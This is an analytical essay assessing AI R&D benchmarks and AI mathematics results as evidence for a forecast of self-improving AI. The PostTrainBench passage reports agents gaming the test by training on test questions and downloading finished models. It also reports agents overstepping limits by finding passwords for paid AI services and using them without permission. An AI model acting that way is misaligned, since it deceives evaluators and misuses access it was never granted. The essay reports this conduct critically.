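| Anthropic's training-speed task | Speed up the code that trains a small model | Speed relative to the starting code; a person needs 4 to 8 hours to reach 4 times | 2.9 times (2025) | 52 times (2026) |

None of the six covers keeping thousands of chips working together through a large training run, which is one of the hardest engineering jobs at a frontier company.

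### Fixing faults and finishing longer tasks

The AI system never sees the tests used to judge its repairs on SWE-bench. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, then released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that the engineers considered sound. This became the version that developers usually report. The 2% in Clark's comparison dates from 2023, so it must come from the original collection, while the 93.9% is almost certainly a score on Verified. Part of the rise may therefore come from a cleaner set of problems.

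OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, ten weeks before Clark called SWE-bench a reliable proxy for coding skill. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. Engineers audited 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was that the hidden tests required a detail missing from the bug report, such as a particular function name. OpenAI also found that one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could recite parts of the original repairs or problem descriptions, so they had evidently seen some of the answers in training.

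About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the set, are flawed, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which means it failed only about 30 problems and passed at least 50 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. It either guessed the missing details or had memorized them, so the last ten points of Clark's figure are poor evidence of skill. The research group Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" in its guide, *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken too.

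METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, keeps some of its tasks private, which makes memorised answers less of a problem. It pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. An agent then attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In Clark's series, the time horizon rises from 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, about 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

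Clark presented this as growth in how long AI systems can work independently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results and explanations, says the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI system can work independently. Agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR times are also new to the project, so an experienced team member might finish a "12-hour" task much faster.

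The 12-hour figure was very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, explained in March that the suite had few tasks long enough to tell the best models apart. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's results on a suite with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, a length that is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's best guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, which is less than a working week. By May, according to Clark, she thought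 it was reasonable to expect about 100 hours, which is more than a working week.

### Reproducing research and building on it

In the CORE-Bench benchmark, an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper. It has to install the right software libraries, get the code to run and use the output to answer set questions. AI researchers do a lot of this work, because they usually need to get an existing method running before improving it. In December 2025 one of the benchmark's creators declared it solved.

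However, the package already contains everything needed for a correct answer. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) describes a harder test, from October, in which the developers delete the part of a paper's code that was the paper's contribution. An agent has to write a replacement that beats the deleted code on tests the agent hasn't seen. Twelve agents tried the 48 tasks. No attempt succeeded on 16 of them, but on the other 32 at least one agent matched or beat the published research. This is much stronger evidence than CORE-Bench that agents can improve software, although people had chosen each problem and shown, by publishing, that it had a solution.

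MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning system for a given set of data. An agent succeeds in a competition if its entry would have earned at least a bronze medal on the human leaderboard. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) reported the first result, a 16.9% success rate, for one of the company's models. The 64.4% that Clark cites came from a Google model inside an agent program that searched through many possible solutions.

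An agent can do well at this sort of contest without new ideas. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), researchers gave four agents 25 scientific problems, a working solution to each, and eight powerful processors for 12 hours. To improve the solutions, the agents mostly used the same standard engineering techniques, whatever the science, and rarely devised anything specific to the problem. The models date from early 2026, so the newest may be more inventive. A lack of new ideas hardly matters for Clark's first premise, because engineering requires good use of standard techniques.

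### Training other models

PostTrainBench comes closest to the work Clark's forecast is about. An agent receives a small base model, one target test and ten hours on a single high-end processor. It has to find data, choose a method and train the model to do as well as possible on that test. The benchmark pairs four base models with seven tests, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and health, for 28 combinations. The score is a weighted average of the finished models' results. For comparison, the official versions of the four models, post-trained by their developers' staff, score 51.1%.

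Agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could train for one test at a time, while an official model has to be useful for everything. But the companies were not limited to ten hours on one processor. Clark took the April scores of 25–28% to mean that agents achieved about half the improvement that people did. That is slightly too high because base models don't start from zero. If the base models scored 10% before post-training, a score of 28% would be an improvement of 18 points, or 44% of the 41 points that people gained.

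*PostTrainBench* (2026) reports that some of the agents also cheated. They trained on the test questions, downloaded finished models instead of training their own, or found passwords for paid AI services and used them without permission.

Scores have risen quickly since the spring. Clark wrote in *Import AI 468* that by August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 41.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 34.1%. Opus 5 scored 44.7% when it ran inside Locus, a program that the startup Intology built to turn language models into researchers. The benchmark's creators checked the Locus result for cheating.

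Intology then removed the time limit and called the new version PostTrainBench+. Locus scored 51.6% after using more than 4,000 processor-hours, over 14 times the 280 hours that all 28 combinations take under the normal rules. Clark reported this as beating the human baseline, but Intology said more narrowly that the finished models beat the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the four base models. The 51.6% is therefore not comparable to the 51.1% average for all four. Clark still treated the standard record as unbroken and guessed that an AI system would pass 51.1% before the end of 2026.

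He took the ten points that Locus added to Opus 5 as a sign that people underestimate today's models. But programs of this kind can also contain human knowledge. *TrainExplorer* (2026) notes that one of them, AutoTrainess, gives agents a structured way of working that incorporates people's expertise in training models. Those people deserve some of the credit for its results. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce large numbers of post-training tasks for models to learn from, with the aim of putting the skill into the model itself. If that works, agents should need less guidance from people.

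FrontierML, the benchmark with a spending budget, compares AI with a person more directly. With $10, Clark reported, Opus 5.5 gained 45.4 points and the human researcher gained 56, a gap of 10.6. With $200, Opus 5.5 trailed by 7.3 points, so it improved more than the researcher did with the extra money, though it needed the larger budget to do slightly better than the researcher did with $10. The budgets exclude the researcher's pay, which would have used up $10 in minutes. A company that counted that pay might already prefer the agent for some of these jobs.

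The most striking figure in Clark's essay, the 52-fold speed-up, needs careful reading. In June Anthropic warned that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautioned against reading it as a gain in real training speed. It considered comparisons between models and with people more informative. Models went from a speed-up of about 3 times to 52 times in a year. A skilled person reaches 4 times in four to eight hours, though nobody has said what a person would reach in a month.

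In July METR (2026) tested agents on code with much less room for improvement. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time, and METR started from the 78th record, about 86 seconds. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each further 1% of speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR spent more than $10,000 on agents and estimated that the best ones were better value than people only up to a budget of at most about $3,000, enough for an improvement of little more than 1%. Two older models found no real improvement. METR's setup was probably wasteful, since the agents ran many unnecessary experiments, but METR doubted that a better setup would raise the maximum speed-up much.

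The two results, 52 times and about 1%, differ mostly because their starting points did. Frontier companies have strong reasons to tune their training code thoroughly, so the speedrun is probably the better guide to how much an agent could improve it. Even small gains are valuable at that scale, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found some that experts had missed.

### Code written inside Anthropic

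Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, added figures from inside the company. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The 80% refers to new code across the whole company, though the BBC misreported it as the share of Claude's own code that Claude had written.

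Anthropic also gave examples of what the code did. In April Claude made over 800 repairs that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. When a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the single setting responsible in about two hours, while Anthropic would normally have expected it to take two or three days. The public tests leave out this kind of large-scale engineering, though one success is little evidence of how often Claude fails. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude judged the results.

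The company chose which figures to publish, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that it was preparing to go public at the time. But the company said the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

One reason is that a line of code has no fixed value. A programmer can solve the same problem in 50 lines or 500, and when code takes less effort to write, people write more of it for minor purposes. Anthropic's staff were building exploratory tools and doing long-postponed tidying. This work is useful, but the company had previously judged much of it not worth an engineer's time.

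Code is also only an input to research. A researcher may write thousands of lines to test an idea that doesn't work, and the most valuable change of the year could be ten lines long.

The parts of the job that haven't sped up also limit the overall pace, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose that engineering takes 80% of a project's time and human judgement the other 20%. If engineering becomes eight times faster, the whole project becomes about 3.3 times faster. If engineering took no time at all, the project would still be only five times faster. Anthropic had already met this problem when its engineers could not review code as quickly as Claude produced it.

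Estimates of the productivity gain are therefore lower than eightfold. In March, the median estimate among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. The estimate from METR's own survey was about twofold. METR's November estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving is also about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

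The June essay includes two results that go beyond engineering. In the first, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

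For the second, Anthropic picked 129 moments from its researchers' past sessions with Claude when the researcher had chosen badly. Given only the session up to that point, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

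### Flaws in one test and flaws in all of them

Clark responds to complaints about any single test by saying that the overall trend matters more. This response holds up well where the tests have different flaws. Memorised answers inflate SWE-bench scores, but they cannot explain how agents replaced the deleted research in FrontierCS 2. Cheating affected some early runs of PostTrainBench, but scores kept rising under stricter checks.

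The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation.

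However, equal multiples on METR's chart represent unequal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI systems a 30-minute task is hardly harder than a 2-minute one, while difficulty rises steadily at longer lengths. This strengthens Clark's case, because the jump from 4 to 40 minutes in his series was easier than it looks and the later jump from 40 minutes to 6 hours was a bigger achievement.

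A computer can check the answers in nearly all of these tests, a flaw that averaging the results cannot remove. Code passes its tests or fails them, and a training program's running time can be measured in seconds. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks because software can reward correct results millions of times, so models improve fastest at the work that benchmarks measure most easily. Clark conceded this point for chip kernels, but it applies to the other tests too. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when software scores it.

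METR's November update included some tasks without a checkable answer. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, an ordinary part of AI R&D. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same generation of models could complete a week's worth of well-specified engineering.

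### Why engineering alone pointed to 2028

If AI R&D consisted only of work with checkable answers, these results would support a date well before the end of 2028. In May, Clark's doubts about AI's creativity kept him from forecasting an earlier date. He thought AI could probably improve itself by engineering alone, but more slowly, so he considered 2028 more likely.

The engineering tests have given him little reason to change that view since, because progress has not been faster than he expected. Time horizons have grown to about a working week, less than the 100 hours he had mentioned for the end of the year. PostTrainBench scores rose quickly, from 28% to 44.7% in four months, but he had written in May that tests of this kind usually see dramatic gains within a year. In October, Clark cited none of these tests as a reason for bringing his forecast forward.

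## Creativity as the missing ingredient, and the evidence from mathematics

In his May essay, Clark asked whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity, which overturned the accepted picture of space and time, or like building with Lego, where many ordinary bricks are fitted together. It seemed to Clark that AI could not yet invent radical ideas. He believed that AI research needs some "creativity and heterodox insights" to move forward, and he gave this as his reason for not expecting self-improving AI in 2027.

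In the same essay, though, he argued that AI might not need radical ideas to automate its own development. He quoted Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, which he thought still felt right. His examples of inspiration were the transformer and the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of a model runs for each word, so a large model takes less computation to run. He thought that most other progress was perspiration, and that AI had become very good at it.

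If AI research is nearly all perspiration, it is not obvious why a lack of inspiration should delay self-improving AI by a year. Clark's answer was that an uncreative AI would be slower. The number of successors the AI has to build also matters. Companies have built many generations of models on the transformer, which dates from 2017. An AI system that had to produce one better model could likewise rely on existing ideas, but one that had to produce many generations would eventually use those up and need its own. Creativity therefore matters less for the May forecast, which required a single successor, than for October's "full RSI", which requires a series.

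### New solutions, new methods and new questions

People use the word "creative" for at least three abilities, and AI research draws on all of them:

- A new solution is an answer that nobody had found to a problem someone else has set. Making a slow training program faster often takes one.
- A new method is a technique that also works on other problems. The transformer's inventors designed it for translation, and it now underlies models of nearly every kind.
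- A new question is a problem that nobody had posed and that turns out to be worth solving. Around 2020, researchers asked exactly how a language model's performance depends on its size, and the answer persuaded companies to train much larger ones.

Many people are brilliant at solving the problems they are given but never pose a good one themselves. An AI system could have the same weakness, and it would become obvious only once people no longer chose what the system worked on.

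Clark did not separate these abilities in May or in the October passage. He came closest in August, when he wrote that AI systems could now solve extremely hard problems "where the direction has been pre-defined by humans", and that it remained to be seen whether they could generate their own questions.

### What Clark had seen by May

He had three pieces of evidence about creativity in May, and none of them was strong.

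The first came from the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which range from famous puzzles to minor ones that hardly anyone has tried. A team of mathematicians ran a system built on Google's Gemini model on about 700 of them. By Clark's count, it solved 13, or just under 2%, and the team considered only one of those interesting. They described it as a "slightly non-trivial" problem of "mild" mathematical interest on which related work already existed.

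Clark also cited a new proof by researchers at Google DeepMind and three universities, who said they had discovered it with "very substantial input" from Gemini and related tools. He called this a centaur, a partnership of human and machine. A joint proof is hard to use as evidence about AI alone, because a reader cannot tell whether the decisive idea came from the researchers or the AI.

The third piece of evidence, which Clark pointed out, was that AI had not produced a more impressive flash of insight than Move 37 in ten years. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played that move, the 37th of the second game, in 2016, in a match it won against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The move astonished professional players, who at first took it for a mistake, and it became the standard example of a machine having an original idea. Clark took the lack of a more impressive example since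 then as weak evidence against creative AI.

Move 37 was a new solution to a set problem, how to win at Go. AlphaGo could practise against itself millions of times because Go has fixed rules and every game ends with an undisputed result. Mathematics offers a similar advantage, since a proof is either valid or not. Clark's example of machine creativity therefore already raised the question of whether AI systems could show such creativity in a field without a clear way to judge results.

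### From the unit distance problem to Navier–Stokes

In the October passage, Clark mentioned a tremendous advance in AI's ability to make "creative-seeming math breakthroughs", but he named none of them. In a lecture to the IMF five days later, he named the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and "several open Erdos problems", and gave a score for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. He probably had these advances in mind when he wrote the newsletter, since the main ones had already appeared. The table adds two other results from the months between his forecasts.

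| Result in 2026 | What the AI contributed | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved (May) | Arrangements of points better than the supposed best | The problem |
| Jacobian conjecture disproved (July) | The counterexample | The problem, the request for a counterexample and much of the later explanation |
| Ten open problems solved (by August) | The solutions | The problems |
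| Navier–Stokes problem solved (September) | The proof | The problem, the direction of the agents and, by a disputed account, the method |
| 94% on FrontierMath (by October) | The answers | The problems and a way to mark them |

In 1946, Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat sheet. Mathematicians believed for almost 80 years that a grid-like arrangement came close to the maximum. On 20 May, 16 days after Clark's essay, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. According to Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI Just Solved a Problem That Stumped Mathematicians for 80 Years*, the model discovered a new family of arrangements that beats the grid. This is a much more significant result than 13 mostly minor solutions in 700 attempts. Other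 mathematicians can also adapt the new family, which makes it closer to a method than a single answer would be.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that move every point in space to another point, using formulas that contain only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never crushes any region flat. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that any map with a constant non-zero determinant can be undone by another map of the same type. 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, compares the problem to asking whether two different places on a stretched and twisted rubber sheet can end up on top of each other if no small patch ever collapses.

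They can. On 19 July, the evening of the World Cup final, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, was discussing the conjecture with a friend, Akhil Mathew. Mathew asked whether anyone could find a counterexample, and Alpöge passed the task to Claude Fable 5. The model came back with a map that sends the point (x, y, z) to the point (P, Q, R). With u as shorthand for 1 + xy, its formulas are:

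- P = u³z + y²u(3u + 1)
- Q = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)
- R = x(5 − 3u − x²z)

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so it doubles every volume and reverses its orientation, as a mirror does. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all land on (−1/4, 0, 0). Nobody can undo the map, because all three starting points lead to the same destination. Checking this takes a few minutes with a pencil, so readers don't have to trust Alpöge, who works for the company that sells the model.

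Finding the map is harder. With u substituted and the brackets expanded, the longest term is a product of seven variables, counting repeats. A polynomial of that degree in three variables can have up to 120 terms, so three of them can have up to 360 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ maps to try, far too many for any computer. The model must have had some way of narrowing the search, whether or not that counts as inspiration.

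In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) wrote that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the example, beyond the fact that he had used AI. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, set out to show how someone could have found a counterexample without AI, using only very elementary mathematics. His success can be read in two ways. Perhaps the model had an insight that experts had missed for 87 years despite having all the tools. Or perhaps most experts were trying to prove the conjecture, and the model succeeded because someone had asked it to disprove it. Van den Essen also already knew that a counterexample existed, which makes finding one much easier.

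An explanation of the counterexample followed within days, and people did much of the work. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, records that the mathematician Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples by 20 July. By 23 July, according to the same paper, another mathematician, Speyer, had a geometric explanation in which the map sweeps along the tangent lines of a curve. Gao then built counterexamples in every dimension above two. The main idea was Gao's, and Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing. Andy Jiang also used AI to find a geometric account a day after the announcement, according to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), but it left a gap that several mathematicians then worked to fill.

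The counterexample was a new solution, and people and AI developed the methods together afterwards. 李, in *Fable“证伪”雅可比猜想，一纸公式破解百年数学难题！*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 proposed a repaired version of the conjecture, with an extra condition on how the map behaves far from the origin. Repairing a broken conjecture is a normal part of mathematics and poses a new question, but a modest one, because the old conjecture suggests most of it.

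By August an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model had solved ten open problems in fields from group theory to cryptography. The computer scientist Henry Yuen, whom Clark quoted, wrote of these questions, "I feel their importance in my bones". In May Clark had seen one solution of mild interest, so the quality had risen greatly in about three months. The success rates are harder to compare, because the Erdős figures include the failures and Clark doesn't say how many problems the model attempted besides these ten.

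#### The fluid equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Engineers use them every day, but nobody had known whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether the equations can "blow up", with the fluid reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Only one of the seven had been solved before 2026.

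On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that blowup can occur. Smithsonian Magazine describes the company's scenario as a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, a total of roughly a century of agent time. They ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The company verified the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

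Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the announcement to mathematicians at OpenAI and describes the agents as "under their direction". The origin of the central idea is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on related problems and says they made significant progress in August. Scientific American reported his allegation that word of their method reached OpenAI, whose researchers then finished the work with a single prompt. OpenAI denies the allegations. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, notes that Buckmaster's complaint accompanied a hastily published version of the pair's own results.

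The dispute matters to Clark's premise because it is about where the method came from. If OpenAI is right, its agents found both the method and the proof, which would be the best evidence of creativity Clark had when he changed his forecast. If Buckmaster is right, people outside OpenAI had already identified a promising approach, and the agents carried it through. That would still be extraordinary, but more like the perspiration in Edison's remark.

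Mathematicians also argued about whether OpenAI had solved the right problem. OpenAI's blowup requires a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, but many mathematicians care most about whether a fluid can blow up without one. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. The dispute matters more for the prize than for Clark's forecast, because the version with a force had been open just as long.

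FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred problems selected by professional mathematicians, provides the only numerical evidence in this group. According to Clark, the best AI systems solved 2% of the problems when the benchmark came out in November 2024 and 94% by October 2026. The rise shows how reliable the models have become. But like most benchmarks, FrontierMath consists of set problems, so even a perfect score would not show whether models can pose new questions, and would show little about whether they can devise new methods. The solved conjectures are better evidence of creativity, though they are too few and too varied to plot as a trend.

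### Frontier science as a test of creativity

Clark gave his fullest argument in the IMF lecture. He said that doing true frontier science "implicitly tests for" creativity, because a scientist who extends the limits of knowledge cannot simply repeat what others have done. In many of the mathematical cases, he said, AI systems had supplied core insights that made the solution possible. He added examples from other sciences, including viruses that researchers had designed with AI and laboratory equipment that AI systems can operate remotely. He put most weight on the fact that the same frontier model was used in most of these cases. Most of us would think a person who excelled in several sciences had a general gift, and Clark drew a similar conclusion about the models.

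Clark's longest example was TheoPhysEval, a test of 50 problems in theoretical physics. Physicists around the world contributed the problems and their own answers, none of which had been published, so the models couldn't have memorised the solutions. Suvrat Raju, an Indian physicist whom Clark quoted at length, did not know of anyone who could solve a significant fraction of the problems without AI.

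GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high eighties. When the organisers looked into its mistakes, the model disputed several of the experts' answers. The experts rechecked their calculations and found subtle errors in several of them. Astra's score rose to 98%, or 49 out of 50, so about five answers changed in its favour. Clark compared this to the scene in a film where the pupil overtakes the teacher.

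The story is impressive, but it is mainly evidence of accuracy. The problems were well-defined calculations, each with a single right answer, and a typical one would take a leading expert about a day or less. Someone can find an error deep in a colleague's calculation by doing the same calculation more carefully. TheoPhysEval therefore adds less to the case for creativity than the Jacobian counterexample does. But Clark's argument also needs evidence of strong performance outside pure mathematics, and TheoPhysEval provides it. No computer could certify the answers to its problems, and even the answer key contained mistakes.

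Clark offered one other sign of creativity, that people now spend a lot of time trying to decode what AI systems have discovered. This was true of the Jacobian counterexample. However, the difficulty of understanding a result is evidence of creativity only if it comes from a new idea, and a result can also be hard to understand because it is long and badly organised.

### Does skill in mathematics carry over to AI research?

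Clark's case for the earlier date depends on creativity in mathematics carrying over to AI research. He assumed in the lecture that it would, but had been less sure in May. The strongest reason to doubt it is that mathematics, unlike much of AI research, produces proofs that a computer can check.

A checker makes reinforcement learning effective, as it does for the engineering tests. After training, it also lets a model working on an open problem make thousands of wild guesses and discard the wrong ones with very little work.

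If 10,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and Lean will separate the valid proof from the failures. Now suppose the agents are instead proposing better ways to train a model, with the same odds, and each proposal is tested in a small experiment. These experiments are noisy, because two training runs with the same settings can end in different scores. If 1% of useless ideas pass by chance, about 100 of them will pass, along with perhaps one good one.

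Repeating the experiment would remove most of the false successes, so cost is a bigger difficulty than noise. At $10 each, the smallest budget in the FrontierML benchmark, 10,000 experiments would cost $100,000. At $10 million each, roughly the limit of what Mirendil spent on its coding model, they would cost $100 billion. The method that worked on Navier–Stokes, having huge numbers of agents try things until one succeeds, is therefore practical for AI research only where small experiments give reliable answers. Some findings from small models fail on large ones, and small-scale testing cannot show which.

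A Google DeepMind paper that Clark quoted in issue 475 makes a similar point about science in general. It predicts that physical resources and empirical validation will hold AI scientists back more than any shortage of promising ideas. In AI research, the scarce physical resource is chips.

The study that made Clark hesitate in August is the most direct evidence that skill in mathematics might not carry over. Researchers from Princeton and nine other institutions gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, whose authors rejected the agents' results. Clark reported that the agents settled early on a narrow set of approaches, found it hard to abandon the unpromising ones and did not respond to feedback on their experiments. The questions were already set, so the agents' failures were in method and judgement. Clark compared this with Anthropic's experiment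 on supervising stronger models, in which a person had to point some of the agents in good directions before they explored creatively enough.

This happened in the same summer as the mathematical breakthroughs, which suggests that an AI system can be outstanding at one kind of research and poor at the other. But the study covered only two papers, and it did not use the models behind the breakthroughs. Claude Fable 5 found the Jacobian counterexample, and an unreleased OpenAI model solved the ten open problems.

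#### The case that it does carry over

The best reply is that human researchers face the same slow, noisy experiments and can't run 10,000 full-sized training runs either, yet they have made rapid progress. An AI system that replaced them would need judgement as good as theirs about which experiments to run, but not a perfect checker. The lack of a checker for AI research explains why AI systems became good at mathematics first, but it doesn't prevent them from becoming good at AI research later.

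Many questions in AI research also have quick, measurable answers. In September, the Chinese company Zhipu described how an agent running on its GLM-5.3 model had helped prepare a faster version of that model for release. In less than two weeks, the work tripled the amount of text the system could process in a given time. Zhipu advised others who want to automate such work to provide feedback that is fast, objective, specific about where a fault lies, and takes few resources to produce. Lean provides much the same kind of feedback for mathematics. However, Zhipu's work was engineering, and people defined the goals, so it supports the first step of Clark's argument more than the third.

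Newer models have also shown some skill at handling misleading experiments. In November Clark described SciResearch-Eval, a benchmark from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which an agent has to measure how a material conducts heat. The agent can design only four experiments of its own, and the simulator it uses to interpret them may leave out some of the physics. When physics was missing, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 gave reliable results at their default settings, and older models failed at every setting. People chose the problem, which is a standard laboratory one, but it does test whether an AI system can notice that its evidence is untrustworthy, a skill it would not learn from a proof checker.

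Better mathematics could also improve AI research more directly, by explaining how models learn. Resolution, an AI safety startup, spent about a week and an estimated $135,000 having agents translate a deep theorem of geometry into 600,000 lines of Lean. The company wants to use the theorem to study how training shapes what a model learns. The idea is promising, but Resolution has so far produced groundwork for this research, not a better way to train a model.

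Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers it plausible that "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear measure of success, will hold AI up after it surpasses human AI researchers and before it surpasses experts at almost everything. A holdup at that stage would do little to delay the self-improving AI that Clark forecasts, which only requires AI to surpass human AI researchers. But AI research is itself partly fuzzy, because deciding whether a model's score is worth raising is much harder than measuring whether it has risen.

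On balance, the mathematical results refute Clark's claim in May that AI had not shown creativity in a major way, at least for new solutions and probably for some new methods. They are weaker evidence for the earlier date, because mathematics suits AI for reasons that AI research only partly shares. AI could well have reached this level in mathematics by October even if full RSI were still many years away. The results therefore justify a modest shift, such as from 30% to 35% for 2027, but probably not a rise to 50% by themselves. TasteVal should count for more because it tests AI research directly.

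### Proofs that came after the forecast

AI has made even more striking progress in mathematics since then. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. A Claude model had found the core of another refutation on 16 October with no human input. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. These results came too late to be among Clark's reasons on 12 October, but they make it much harder to argue that the summer's results were flukes.

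These results do less to settle whether the skill carries over to other work, because Lean could check them all. The Riemann proof also illustrates how a result can be hard to read without being full of ideas. It first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 within a week.

A smaller case is the most interesting one for the question of initiative. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Clark called the work "mostly automated". The system had a complete proof on the third day and later improved the result twice. It moved on to related open problems only after the company's staff assigned them.

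## TasteVal and how it measures research judgement

Clark's other new evidence comes from AI research itself. It is TasteVal, a benchmark that P-Zero Research published in October 2026. Like Anthropic's June essay, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates engineering from research judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they set out to measure it separately from coding skill. Both had earlier worked on MLE-bench, the benchmark built from Kaggle competitions.

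TasteVal covers only part of research taste, because the problem is always given. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes choosing a problem from choosing how to approach it, and TasteVal measures only the second skill, which Jaffe and Sherburn call experimental research taste. A model can have one skill without the other. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (November 2026), Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies in political economy than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

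Most earlier tests of research judgement relied on past research, for example by having models rank finished papers or by checking whether a model's ideas resembled papers that later became influential. In contests such as MLE-bench, nobody knows in advance how an entry will score, but a brilliant programmer with poor judgement can still do well. In TasteVal, the model chooses experiments before anyone knows the outcome, and something else does the programming.

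### One run from start to finish

The eight tasks in the benchmark are secret, but the paper includes a similar one that the developers didn't use. The task is to train a very small language model, with 33.5 million parameters, to predict text in nine languages. The training data may contain 500 million tokens, taken from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of uncleaned web pages. The training program is fixed apart from a few settings. The score is the model's average prediction error on clean text, with every language counting equally.

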